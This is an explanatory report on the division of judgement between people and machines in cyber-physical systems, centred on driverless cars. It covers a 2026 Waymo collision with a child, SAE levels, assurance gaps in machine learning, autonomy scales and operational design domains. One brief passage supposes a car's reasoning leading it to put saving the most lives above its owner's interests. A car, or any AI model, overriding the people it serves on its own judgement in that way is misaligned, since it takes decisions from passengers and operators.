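# Autonomy in cyber-physical systems and the division of judgement between people and machines

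## Cyber-physical systems and the two places where judgement is needed

A driverless car is a cyber-physical system because its software senses and controls a physical process, the movement of a vehicle through traffic. Aircraft flight controls, industrial robots and traffic signals that adjust to the cars in front of them are also cyber-physical systems. Engineers have handed such systems more and more of the decisions that drivers, pilots and operators used to make. People and machines then have to share the decisions that arise during use, and somebody has to decide whether the machine is good enough to use at all. A minor crash in California in January 2026 involved both kinds of decision.

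At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January, an empty Jaguar I-Pace operated by the self-driving car company Waymo was heading north on 24th Street in Santa Monica, having just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. Its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, was in control. Five cars were queued in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old got out of the last one, went towards its front and hurried into the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked and struck her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, which has yet to determine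 the probable cause.

### From the sensor to the brake

The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), produced by a group that the US standards institute NIST convened, defines these systems as ones that integrate computation, communication, sensing and actuation with physical systems "to fulfill time-sensitive functions". Actuation means turning a command into movement. The system works in a closed loop, in which it measures its surroundings, calculates, acts, and then measures surroundings that its own action has changed. Time matters because the surroundings keep changing while the system calculates. A car at 17 mph covers about 25 feet every second, so if a correct decision to brake comes half a second late, the car has already travelled about 12 feet further. The framework lists several roles for people. They can control the system or share control of it, use it, consume its output,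 or be measured and acted upon by it. The child in Santa Monica was in the last role without having chosen it.

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. For a car, it helps to divide the cycle further, into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

Sensing gives raw measurements: brightness from the cameras, distances from the lidar (which times reflected laser pulses), and distances and speeds from the radar. While the child is still behind the Suburban, these measurements may contain nothing about her. Perception turns the measurements into objects with positions and speeds, such as a row of stopped cars, a kerb and, once part of her comes into view, a pedestrian. McDermid and colleagues call the measurements and objects together the world model. Prediction extends that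 model a few seconds ahead: the queue will probably stay where it is, and the pedestrian will probably carry on into the lane. In planning, the system chooses an action, such as holding its speed, slowing down, steering away or braking hard. Control converts the choice into brake pressure and steering angle and corrects both as the car responds. By then new measurements have arrived and the cycle has started again.

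A current learned system has much the same inputs and outputs. *ML at Waymo*, a set of slides by Tsui (2026), shows camera, lidar and radar data going in, and objects, predictions about other road users and driving actions coming out. Waymo (2026) describes its system as using fast processing for real-time control and slower processing, with a model that handles both images and language, for rare and complicated scenes.

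The steps can go wrong separately. McDermid and colleagues recommend one safety analysis for errors in the world model and another for decisions that would be undesirable even if the world model were perfect. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If that is right, perception and emergency braking worked about as well as anyone could expect. The earlier decision to pass a line of stopped cars beside a school at 17 mph remains open to question. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet before.

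### Judgement in operation and judgement in assurance

The choice of speed and the choice to brake are both judgement in operation, which means deciding what to do in the situation at hand. Judgement in assurance means deciding, before or during deployment, whether the system is safe enough to operate. Five days after the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, began to make that second kind of judgement. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an inquiry into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. The inquiry covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of driving system, and NHTSA expects to examine how the designers intended that system to behave around schools. The car had about a second to respond to events on one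 street, while the regulator has months to reach a decision that applies to a fleet.

(The two agencies do not describe quite the same street. The NTSB has a queue at a stop sign, NHTSA a double-parked SUV with others nearby. The difference may bear on how much warning the scene gave.)

Either kind of judgement can fall to a person, a machine or both, and the Santa Monica case includes examples of nearly every combination. The car braked on its own, and no person could have intervened in time because nobody was inside. A Waymo worker in Novi, Michigan, then decided to phone the emergency services, without any input from the car. Later, the same worker gave the car directions to move to the kerb. The worker and the car shared that decision because this was remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere supplies information or advice while the vehicle keeps control of the driving.

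On the assurance side, people at NHTSA weigh the evidence, but machines produce some of it. Waymo reports that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Because energy rises with the square of speed, an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But the comparison is Waymo's own, and it appears to take the approach to the queue as given. It does not show whether an attentive driver, seeing the school traffic, would already have been going slower, which is close to what NHTSA wants to know.

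Machines also do much of the judging before a car reaches the road. Waymo (2026), introducing its simulator, describes billions of miles driven in virtual worlds, more than people could watch. A program called the Critic evaluates the driving and identifies weaknesses. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents it as a strength that the Driver, Simulator and Critic all run on the same underlying model. But if that model has a blind spot, such as for partly hidden children, the Driver and the Critic may share it. People still set the standard for passing and decide whether to believe the result, so the judgement is shared, but how much of it they make depends on how closely they check.

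### Who monitors and who takes over

The car industry has a standard way of dividing judgement in operation between people and machines. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes J3016, which sorts driving automation into six levels. The relevant differences between the levels are who must watch the road and who must take over when the automation cannot carry on. The descriptions below follow NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* and the NTSB's summary of the standard.

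| Level | Who monitors the road | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | The driver, even when the car both steers and controls its speed (Level 2) | The driver, at any moment |
| 3 | The system | A person, when the system asks |
| 4 | The system, within limited areas or conditions | The system, which must reach a safe stop by itself |
| 5 | The system, on all roads and in all conditions | The system |

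The important changes are between Levels 2 and 3, where the machine takes over the duty to keep watch, and between Levels 3 and 4, where it also takes over the duty to recover when something goes wrong. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, describes the first change with the sentence "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), an early summary table since superseded, already included the second change, stating that a Level 4 system copes even if a person fails to respond to a request to intervene.

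These are roles, and a person can neglect a role while still holding it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains that someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. The level belongs to whichever feature is engaged at the time, so one car can have features at several levels. Automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car has no level because it steps in only for a moment. In Waymo's system, which the company classes as Level 4, the same hard braking is part of the driving. The worker in Michigan therefore had no duty under the levels to watch 24th Street or to take over. The levels divide up the jobs but don't measure how well anyone does them, and critics dispute their use as a scale of autonomy.

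### What a specification is for

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) provides most of the vocabulary for discussing judgement in assurance. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, such as a car passing close to hidden pedestrians at speed. Risk is the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. A failure is a departure from specified or implicitly expected behaviour. Validating a system's requirements means showing that meeting them would make the system safe in its actual surroundings. Verifying the system means showing that the system as built meets those requirements.

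According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), the United Nations and European Union rules for automated vehicles both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, not of all risk, with human driving as the baseline. *Risk Management Core* (2023) adds that some risk remains even when a vehicle behaves exactly as its designers specified, because it shares open roads with other people. A car can therefore hit a child without having failed, and deciding whether it failed requires knowing what it should have done.

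In conventional safety engineering, engineers answer that question in writing and in advance. They identify the hazards and set requirements, which state what the system must achieve in the world. They then write specifications, which define how the system's parts must behave to meet those requirements. A requirement might be that the car does not strike pedestrians, and a specification several layers down might set how soon the brakes must reach full pressure after a command. Somebody can check the statements at each layer against those in the layer above, and check the software against the lowest layer. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, relies on this arrangement. A reviewer can trace each hazard down to the piece of software that controls it.

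The checking also gives reasons for confidence about situations nobody has tested. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no feasible amount of testing could establish the very low failure rates that aircraft need, and that self-driving cars may need too. Aircraft makers reach these rates by combining tests with a detailed understanding of the design, which gives them reason to think few faults remain.

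Learning from data breaks the arrangement near the top. Engineers turned to machine learning for perception because nobody can specify, in pixels, what a pedestrian looks like in every posture, coat and angle of light. They collect labelled examples and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) concludes that these examples cannot replace the missing specification. A specification covers every case, including those no one has met, whereas a training set covers only the cases in it. Training does not count as verification either. It forces the model to agree with its examples, as far as the model and the algorithm allow, so this agreement is weak evidence about anything else. For example, a model trained on pictures of children at crossings may have learned to recognise the children partly by the crossings.

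So the chain of checks has a gap, and inspecting the trained model does not close it, because the model's inner workings cannot be read the way a design can. Even a perfect inspection would leave what Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have managed to specify. Human drivers fill in the missing details themselves, but an automated car has to do so without a person's understanding of the context. A hazard can then arise even when every component works. The industry has a second standard, ISO 21448, for hazards like this, which come from an inadequate function. Burton and McDermid point out that it gives no guidance on setting a numerical threshold for how many undiscovered weaknesses are acceptable.

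Two inquiries into Waymo show how much a clear rule helps investigators. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that drove past a stopped school bus on 12 January 2026 while students were boarding. State law forbids this, and the video clearly shows the car doing it. It is harder to establish whether a repair has worked. Waymo had issued a software recall in 2025, and in November 2026 Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reported a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Even so, the investigators know what counts as a violation. "Appropriate caution" beside a queue of parents' cars has no such definition, so the Santa Monica investigators have to work out the standard as well as apply it.

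Safety engineers disagree about how much of the old method still applies. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) proposes relaxing the requirement for a complete specification where a function depends on perception, and carefully specifying the training data instead. McDermid and colleagues also hold that established safety methods remain sound but need supplementing. Bloomfield and Rushby are more doubtful. They think it is infeasible at present to understand learned components well enough, and would rather trust these components as little as possible by surrounding them with simpler parts that engineers can check. They admit that this is a problem in cars, because a part that guards the car must also perceive the road, which usually requires machine learning.

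These proposals are easier to apply when perception, prediction and planning are separate components, each with an output that someone can examine. Developers can instead train a single "end-to-end" model that goes from sensor data to driving actions. Burton and McDermid left such systems out of their 2023 recommendations because they raised too many open questions. By August 2026, a Waymo vice president was warning that competitors increasingly relied on them (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). His company sells a rival product, but concern about how to check end-to-end systems predates that competition.

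## What autonomy and agency mean when behaviour is not written as rules

A pure end-to-end driving model contains no written instruction to slow down beside a school, but it may do so because the drivers in its training recordings did. Engineers call such a system autonomous and, increasingly, "agentic". Both words are older than the technique, and industries use them differently. A regulator needs to know what counts as a decision before settling how much a machine may decide.

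### A decision delegated within limits

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, defines autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity, which may then act within specific boundaries. The Board calls a system automated if it runs on "prescriptive rules that permit no deviations". An autonomous system must be able to devise different courses of action and choose among them to reach a goal, using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation.

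The definition therefore requires permission as well as ability. A test car may be able to drive through Santa Monica but have a permit that confines it to a private track.

A thermostat responds to its surroundings, but it has no alternative courses of action to weigh. It compares the room's temperature with a set value and turns the heating on when the room is too cold. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, similarly states that correcting a local error, such as a deviation in temperature, does not mean that a system selects its behaviour at the level of the task.

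A driverless train on a closed track, carrying hundreds of people with nobody in the cab, is a harder case. If its software follows a stored speed profile, stops at marked points and brakes whenever another train occupies the section ahead, the train is automated in the Board's sense, however few people are involved in running it. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), a framework for classifying AI systems, defines autonomy differently, as the capacity to accomplish objectives independently of human operational control. By that definition the train is autonomous. It is safest to call a machine autonomous only if it reaches its objectives without human operational control and does so by choosing among actions within delegated limits, which this train does not do.

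A robotaxi meets both. When a delivery van blocks the lane, the car can wait, cross the centre line to get past, or take another street. No engineer wrote an instruction for that particular situation. The operator has delegated the choice to the car, within limits on where and how it may drive.

The Board's distinction is unclear because rules can also produce choices. A route planner may consist entirely of hand-written code and still compare thousands of routes, and a train that uses one to get around a blocked junction has begun to choose. Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed set of calculations, so in that sense it also permits no deviations. The distinction holds only if "prescriptive rules" means rules that settle in advance what to do in each situation, not the instructions that make up any program.

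For this reason, *Physical AI* treats autonomy as a continuum, from fixed automation through feedback control and adaptive robotics to goal-directed agency, and allows one system to be at different points in different parts of a task. The Defense Science Board concedes that no machine or person is strictly autonomous, and it sometimes prefers the term "autonomous capabilities". In a robotaxi, for example, locking the doors is automated, while finding a way around the van is autonomous.

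### How driving behaviour arises without written rules

*Physical AI* describes a machine's behaviour as a policy, a function that gives the probability of each available action. Slightly simplified, it is:

a ~ π(a | o, m, g, c)

The action a depends on the observations so far (o), the memory of earlier events (m), the goal (g) and the constraints in force (c). In a rule-based system, engineers write π themselves. In a learned system, they choose a general-purpose model, and training sets its millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers can still write down goals and constraints, but how the car acts on them depends on the training.

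Developers can train the model by imitation, using recordings of what a car's sensors registered and what its human driver did. For each recorded moment the model outputs an action, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers to shrink the average difference between its outputs and the driver's actions. Nobody has to explain why good drivers slow down beside a line of parents' cars. But the model copies bad habits along with good ones. Recordings of competent driving also contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb and recovering, so a small error can put the car in a situation unfamiliar to the model, where its next error is likely to be larger.

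Training can also use rewards. The model drives, usually in simulation, and a program scores the results. Training then makes high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers write the scoring program, and the model learns which driving scores well.

The score can contain judgements that nobody intended to make. Suppose it gives one point for every second saved and takes away 10,000 points for hitting a pedestrian, and that passing a queue of cars quickly saves two seconds. A model that maximises its expected score will pass quickly whenever doing so raises the chance of hitting someone by less than 2 in 10,000. No engineer would write a rule accepting that risk to save two seconds, but the two scores imply one. Adding a penalty for passing too close or braking too hard improves the driving, but it also adds another trade-off that somebody has to get right.

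Developers often combine these methods, starting with demonstrations and improving the result with rewards.

The remaining approach is to give a model a broad objective and rely on its general training to work out the details. *Physical AI* explains that the more detailed a command to a walking robot is, the less the controller has to choose. A command to move at a certain speed leaves the placing of the feet open, whereas a full reference motion leaves much less open. Similarly, "hold 30 mph in this lane" leaves a car little to decide, "take me to the station" leaves it most of the driving decisions, and "take me to a quiet place" also leaves it the choice of destination.

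That last request comes from Yu, Frank and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility*. They point to vision-language-action models, which take in images and language and produce driving actions. One of their examples is OpenDriveVLA, an end-to-end research model published in 2026. They expect such models to supplement conventional driving software in the near term, not replace it. Waymo's system fits that expectation, since it uses its image-and-language model for rare scenes.

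### The rules that remain

Real systems combine learned behaviour with behaviour written as rules, in a mix that varies by function. Porter and colleagues draw on their own and their collaborators' research and development to describe three components that a supplier might sell to carmakers.

The simplest example is automatic emergency braking. A learned model detects vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and then written logic decides whether to brake. The logic uses the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. For a car travelling at 17 mph, a pedestrian 30 feet ahead is about 1.2 seconds away. If the threshold is 1.5 seconds, the system brakes. Anyone can read that rule and test it. But the rule applies only to objects the model detects, so the system won't brake for a child the model misses.

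In the component that overtakes on motorways, models trained on driving data typically make the decisions, though some written constraints remain. In the component that handles junctions, learned policies make most of the decisions and rely only partly on explicit traffic rules. The written part therefore shrinks as the task gets harder, which one would expect if engineers turn to learning where they cannot write adequate rules. As a result, reviewers are least able to read the decisions that are hardest to specify.

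A driving system built around a learned model still uses written rules. Conventional control software turns the model's chosen path into steering and braking, and the operator's limits on roads, speeds and weather narrow what the model may do. Traffic law, even a rule as clear as the Texas law on stopped school buses, affects a car's behaviour only if somebody has put it into the code or the training. Engineers can correct written behaviour by finding and fixing the faulty statement, but to correct learned behaviour they have to add examples or change the score, and then test whether the driving has changed in all the situations that matter.

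### Why one scale is not enough

People ranked machines on a single scale long before driverless cars existed. Porter and colleagues trace this practice to a 1957 account of factory automation and to the scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea robots. Such scales run from a person doing everything to a computer acting without human involvement. The SAE levels also take account of the conditions in which a car can drive, but they still run from human to computer control.

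Each level number combines several properties that need not increase together. A shuttle that follows a fixed campus loop at walking pace and a robotaxi in a busy city can both be Level 4. Carmakers have invented "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", which Porter and colleagues attribute to regulatory uncertainty around Level 3. The numbers also have different meanings across industries. A Level 3 car has a person in reserve to take control, while a Level 3 ship in the International Maritime Organization's classification does not. During the UK Parliament's 2018 debate on automated vehicles, the minister responsible told the House of Lords that the SAE levels were not precise enough for technical standards.

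A single number can mislead in either direction. A manufacturer can present a car as low-risk because it is "just" Level 2, even when its software is largely learned and works in fast, crowded surroundings that make it hard to supervise. Marketing can also make a Level 2 system sound more capable than it is with a name such as "Autopilot". Porter and colleagues cite research in which such names gave people an unjustified belief in a system's safety.

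Researchers have been dividing the single scale of autonomy into several for decades. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed separate levels for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A car with night vision might score high on acquiring information and leave the driver to do everything else. In 2005, a framework for NIST separated the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment and independence from the operator.

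The SAE levels are still useful for telling drivers what their duties are, but it is a mistake to read them as a measure of how capable or dangerous a car is.

### INSYTE's eight dimensions

INSYTE replaces the ladder with eight separate scales, each from 0 to 5. They fall into four pairs.

The two design scales measure underspecification, or how far the system manages without explicit instructions on how to reach its objectives, and adaptiveness, or how well it copes with uncertainty and change. The two functionality scales measure the breadth of its tasks and their depth, meaning how many layers of complex sub-tasks each one involves. Two more scales describe the diversity of the surroundings and their dynamism, meaning how often, how fast and how much they change. The last two measure independence from human intervention and from human oversight. Porter and colleagues separate these because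 a system that rarely needs help may still need constant oversight, for instance because the law requires it.

Users plot the eight scores on a radar chart with one spoke per dimension. Each score has six levels, which allows 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) combinations, so two very different machines are unlikely to have the same chart.

Older scales mostly left out underspecification. Porter and colleagues describe it as a second kind of freedom, in which the machine is free from continuous instruction by its engineers before use, as well as from intervention by its operator during use. The driving examples for Levels 1 and 3 below are theirs, and the other examples are original to this report.

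| Level | Where the system's requirements come from | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Written rules only | Cruise control that holds a set speed |
| 1 | Mostly written rules (typically over two thirds), the rest learned | Emergency braking with learned detection |
| 2 | Some written rules (typically under one third), the rest learned | A planner that applies written priority rules to learned predictions and manoeuvres |
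| 3 | Mostly labelled data, or trial and error in a fully specified environment or with frequent human feedback | Overtaking learned from driving data |
| 4 | Mostly unlabelled data, or trial and error in a partly specified environment or with infrequent human feedback | A model trained largely on unlabelled traffic video |
| 5 | Mostly high-level objectives, perhaps with some learning but no human feedback | A car told to make a journey safely and comfortably, and left to work out how |

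The boundaries between levels are rough. A system with half of its requirements in written rules falls between Levels 1 and 2, and there is no standard way to count requirements. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the framework on systems they knew, including two robotaxis. Porter and colleagues asked them how easy and useful it was, and fifteen thought it could be useful in their work. Their answers do not establish whether two teams would give the same car the same scores.

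### A supervised car and a robotaxi, scored side by side

The example here uses two cars of 2026. One is a privately owned car, such as a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions on motorways and city streets, while its driver must watch the road throughout. The other is a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, which works in a limited area and can request remote assistance. In this example, both have learned most of their driving.

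Porter and colleagues publish scores for the three components described earlier but not for a whole car of either type. This report's author scored the two cars by comparing each with INSYTE's level descriptions and the published component scores.

| Dimension | Emergency braking (published) | Motorway overtaking (published) | Junctions (published) | Supervised car (author's own) | Robotaxi (author's own) |
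|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adaptiveness | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Depth | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Environmental diversity | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Environmental dynamism | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Independence from intervention | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Independence from oversight | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both cars get 3 for underspecification because the published scores give 3 to components that learn their decisions but keep some written constraints. Heavier use of unlabelled video would push either car towards 4. Both get 4 for adaptiveness because they replan around many foreseeable changes. A 5 would require them to respond to unforeseen changes as well and become more resilient over time, which is doubtful for cars that improve through software updates. The 5s for breadth, depth and surroundings follow from the published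 scores for junctions, which both cars have to drive through. Limiting the robotaxi to one part of a city removes some roads and some weather, but it still encounters children, cyclists and roadworks.

The cars differ in the last two rows. The supervised car needs its driver to step in occasionally (2) and to watch all the time (0). The robotaxi needs occasional human help even over long periods (4), and people check on it in unusual circumstances, typically when it sends a request (2). This last score is debatable because operators also review their fleets' records, and Level 4 is described as regular auditing after the event. A robotaxi fits both Levels 2 and 4 because the scale combines how often people check with when they do it.

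On these scores, the two machines face much the same task but differ in how much of it people have delegated to them. The SAE levels also separate them, as Level 2 and Level 4, but a reader could easily conclude that the Level 2 car has an easier job. Similarly, in the published scores, emergency braking is by far the simplest of the three components and also the most independent of people, while the junction component is the most sophisticated and needs constant watching. A single scale would have to rank one of these two components above the other, even though each scores higher on a different measure.

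The supervised car also combines a 5 for depth with a 0 for independence from oversight. Porter and colleagues warn that even expert users are unlikely to be able to verify in real time that a system with great depth is working correctly. Yet this car depends on an ordinary driver to do this throughout the journey.

The scores don't measure how well either car drives. They describe a system as its makers intend to deploy it, so a robotaxi with ten times the crash rate of its rival could have an identical chart. A higher score is also not better, and Porter and colleagues caution against treating the chart as a target because they saw the older levels encourage a race towards ever more autonomy.

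### Autonomy and agency

INSYTE measures how a machine reaches its objectives and how much people help, but it has no separate scale for the machine's ability to interpret or change an objective. Yu and colleagues call this ability agency and argue that it is distinct from autonomy. They define autonomy as the capacity to carry out tasks under internal rules or learned policies without outside control, and agency as the capacity to form or interpret goals, reason about alternatives and adapt to circumstances, often by dealing with people and other machines. By these definitions, the driverless train is highly autonomous but has almost no agency.

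Choices in driving range from brake pressure, through speed, lane, route and destination, to the purpose of the trip. A present-day robotaxi chooses everything up to the route, and the passenger supplies the destination. Yu and colleagues imagine a passenger having a heart attack on the way. A car with high agency would recognise the emergency, call for help and head for a hospital, while a car with low agency would not. In Santa Monica, the car needed autonomy to brake, but it would have needed agency in Yu's sense to recognise that an injured child might need an ambulance, which a remote worker had to do instead.

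A car can also have agency with little autonomy. A person might drive it throughout, while an assistant understands a vague request, proposes a plan and explains why a detour is necessary. Yu and colleagues therefore plot vehicles on a grid with autonomy on one axis and agency on the other. At agency Level 0, a car has basic cruise control and emergency braking. At Level 1 it reroutes around traffic, at Level 2 it responds to "take me to a quiet place", and at Level 3 it negotiates stops or shared rides. At Level 4 it can form its own goals within guardrails, such as booking its own repairs or telling the city about damaged roads.

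The distinction is useful, but the levels have the same fault as the older ladders. They combine language, ethical reasoning, social skill and the use of outside tools into one number, though a car could easily be fluent but poor at ethical reasoning. The two axes are also less independent than they appear in the grid. A car that books its own repairs without asking the owner shows agency, but also autonomy over a task other than driving. Yu and colleagues offer the levels as an illustration and report no experiment that used them to rate real vehicles.

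The distinction changes what somebody has to test and authorise. Testing autonomy means checking whether the car drives safely, but agency also requires somebody to check whether it has understood what people want and to decide which goals it may change without asking. A car may drive perfectly and still divert to a hospital because it has mistaken a sleeping passenger for an unconscious one. Yu and colleagues raise a more troubling possibility, in which a car's reasoning leads it to put saving the most lives above saving its owner. They want clear legal and ethical limits on any intervention in a public emergency.

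### Whether the agency belongs to the machine

One objection is that machine agency is only human agency exercised through a machine. The passenger chooses the destination, the developers choose the training data and the score, and the operator and the regulator set the limits. Even a goal that the car "forms" comes from a capacity that people built and switched on. On this view, saying that the car decided to pass the queue at 17 mph obscures who made the decision. The Defense Science Board's wording gives this argument some support, since a delegated decision requires someone to delegate it.

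The argument is right about where the authority comes from, but it does not fully support its claim about the choices. An employer who sends out a taxi driver also delegates, but does not choose the driver's speed on each street. Defenders of the objection can reply that a driver can understand the instructions, refuse them and take responsibility for the result, whereas a car cannot. Those differences are a good reason not to hold the car responsible, which is a separate legal and moral question, but they do not show that any person considered that queue and chose 17 mph. To predict what the car will do next, engineers still have to study it as something that selects means to an end.

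In practice, the delegation view mainly affects records and investigations. After a crash, investigators would ask who approved the score, who selected the training data and who allowed the car to operate near schools at that hour. An organisation that takes the view seriously will name the person responsible for each of those choices in advance. Tracing responsibility becomes harder as underspecification increases. Investigators may be able to trace a rule-based car's behaviour to a line of code and the person who approved it, but a heavily learned car's behaviour may lead them only to a vast collection of recordings that nobody chose with this situation in mind.

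A relational view locates agency outside the machine, in how a system changes the decisions of the organisation around it. For example, the Critic, the Waymo program that evaluates simulated driving, never steers a car, but if engineers spend their time on the weaknesses it identifies, it influences what they fix, what they leave alone and perhaps when they think a release is ready. On the relational view, the Critic may have more agency than many systems that move. *Physical AI*, by contrast, does not count software that only recommends an action as a physical agent unless one includes the equipment that carries the action out. INSYTE accommodates the relational view slightly, because it scores a system that directs human decisions higher for independence from intervention than one that only informs them.

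Someone who takes the relational view will examine the company as well as the car. They will ask whether engineers still look for faults that the Critic has not flagged, whether remote workers ever reject what the car proposes, and whether managers have cut staff because they assume the software will notice problems. These questions are useful, and a test drive would not answer them. As a definition of agency, though, the view is too broad, because it would include a speed bump, which changes drivers' decisions but pursues no goal.

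## Limiting where and when the machine may act

An operator that delegates driving to a robotaxi sets conditions on where the car may drive, at what speeds and in what weather. Engineers call the full set of conditions the operational design domain (ODD). California's regulations define it as the domain in which a system "is designed to properly operate". The definition concerns what the makers intended, so a car can be well inside its domain and still drive badly. The wider the domain, the more conditions in which somebody has to show that the car is safe.

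### How people write the domain

Most of the vocabulary comes from BSI PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020, and ISO 34503, the international standard that followed in 2023. Both sort the attributes of a domain into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery covers the type of road, its lanes, junctions, bridges and tunnels, and temporary structures such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include rain, snow, fog, smoke and light, as well as whether the car has a radio link and a satellite position. The dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the car's own speed.

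For each attribute, the writers state which values they allow, with numbers where they can. Engineers can measure 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour, but they may disagree about what counts as "light rain". Some limits depend on other attributes, such as a speed limit of 65 mph on a dry road and 45 mph in heavy rain. The writers also have to decide whether anything the document doesn't mention is permitted or forbidden. If it never mentions level crossings, for example, this default determines whether a car may use them.

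Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed with California's utilities regulator in August, covers driverless operation on freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and hours, and in all rain and fog. It rules out driverless operation outside mapped areas or when snow or ice is widespread on the roadway. Waymo also reserves the right to tighten these limits for some or all cars at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather, by adjusting what it calls dynamic operating parameters. Its cars may therefore be operating under tighter limits than those the state approved.

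The sample below is stricter than Waymo's and belongs to no real company.

| Attribute | Sample limit for a robotaxi | How the car checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Mapped streets inside the city boundary | Position against the map |
| Road type | City streets and freeways, up to 65 mph | Map |
| Time | All hours, except beside schools at drop-off and pick-up | Map and clock |
| Visibility | At least 500 feet on freeways | Sensors, with weather reports as a backup |
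| Road surface | No snow, ice or standing water | Sensors, wheel slip and weather reports |
| Roadworks | Open lanes beside works, at reduced speed; never a closed lane | Notices of planned works, then perception of cones, signs and workers |
| Vehicle | Brakes, steering and all required sensors working | Self-tests |

The 500-foot figure comes from the stopping distance. At 65 mph a car covers about 95 feet every second. If it brakes gently, slowing by 10 feet per second each second, it needs v²/2a, or about 450 feet, to stop. Half a second of calculation before the brakes respond adds nearly 50 more. If the car's sensors reach less than 500 feet, it may not be able to stop gently for a stationary object in its lane.

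### What happens at the edge

Some checks happen before the car moves. The routing software leaves out any road that the domain excludes, and the dispatch system can reject a trip that would run into a forecast snowstorm. On the road, the car keeps checking its position against the map, the time against any restricted hours, and its estimates of visibility and road surface against the limits for each. It also tests its equipment, because a blocked lidar, like fog, can end a trip.

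A well-designed car responds before it crosses a limit. It can take another street, leave the freeway at the next exit or slow down so that it needs to see less of the road ahead. Waymo says its system tends to drive more slowly as fog thickens or rain increases. If no such response will keep the car within its limits, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state in which it can wait for help.

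A Level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. Waymo's statement covers cars in service with a trained driver as well as driverless ones. If there is a driver, the system alerts them and they may take over to continue the trip, but the system should be capable of reaching that condition with or without a driver.

Suppose fog closes in on an empty robotaxi on a freeway. The system must determine that it cannot continue and which sensors and controls it can still rely on. Then it looks for a stopping place it can reach with them. A side street beyond the next exit is better than the shoulder, which is usually better than the lane. The car turns on its hazard lights, slows down, moves over if it can, stops, holds its brakes and alerts the operator. If the steering has failed, it may have to stop where it is. The SAE standard allows all these outcomes, from stopping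 in the current lane to leaving traffic altogether.

"Minimal" means the lowest risk the car can reach in the circumstances, which may still be high. A car stopped in a fast lane in fog is in serious danger, as is anyone approaching from behind.

### A boundary the car has to recognise

The central weakness of the operational design domain as a safety measure is that people define its limits in advance, in words or on a map, but the car must detect them on the road. If the car does not detect fog, for example, it will not try to stop on the shoulder. This weakness affects some limits far more than others.

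A car needs little judgement to apply a limit defined by a map or a clock. Software compares the car's coordinates with a boundary on the map, or the time with a timetable, and engineers can test the comparison thoroughly. It can still fail if the map is out of date or the car's estimate of its position is wrong, but engineers know how to look for those faults.

A limit such as "never enter a closed lane" is hard to enforce because the car has to perceive the closure. Road crews mark closures with varying combinations of cones, signs, lights and parked trucks, and they move them during the night. The car usually relies on learned models to recognize a closure, and these may have been trained on few similar ones. The domain is supposed to keep the car away from conditions that its perception cannot handle, but the car depends on the same perception to detect those conditions. Thick fog degrades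 the sensor data in a way that software can measure, but when the model misses a row of cones, there is no such sign of the failure.

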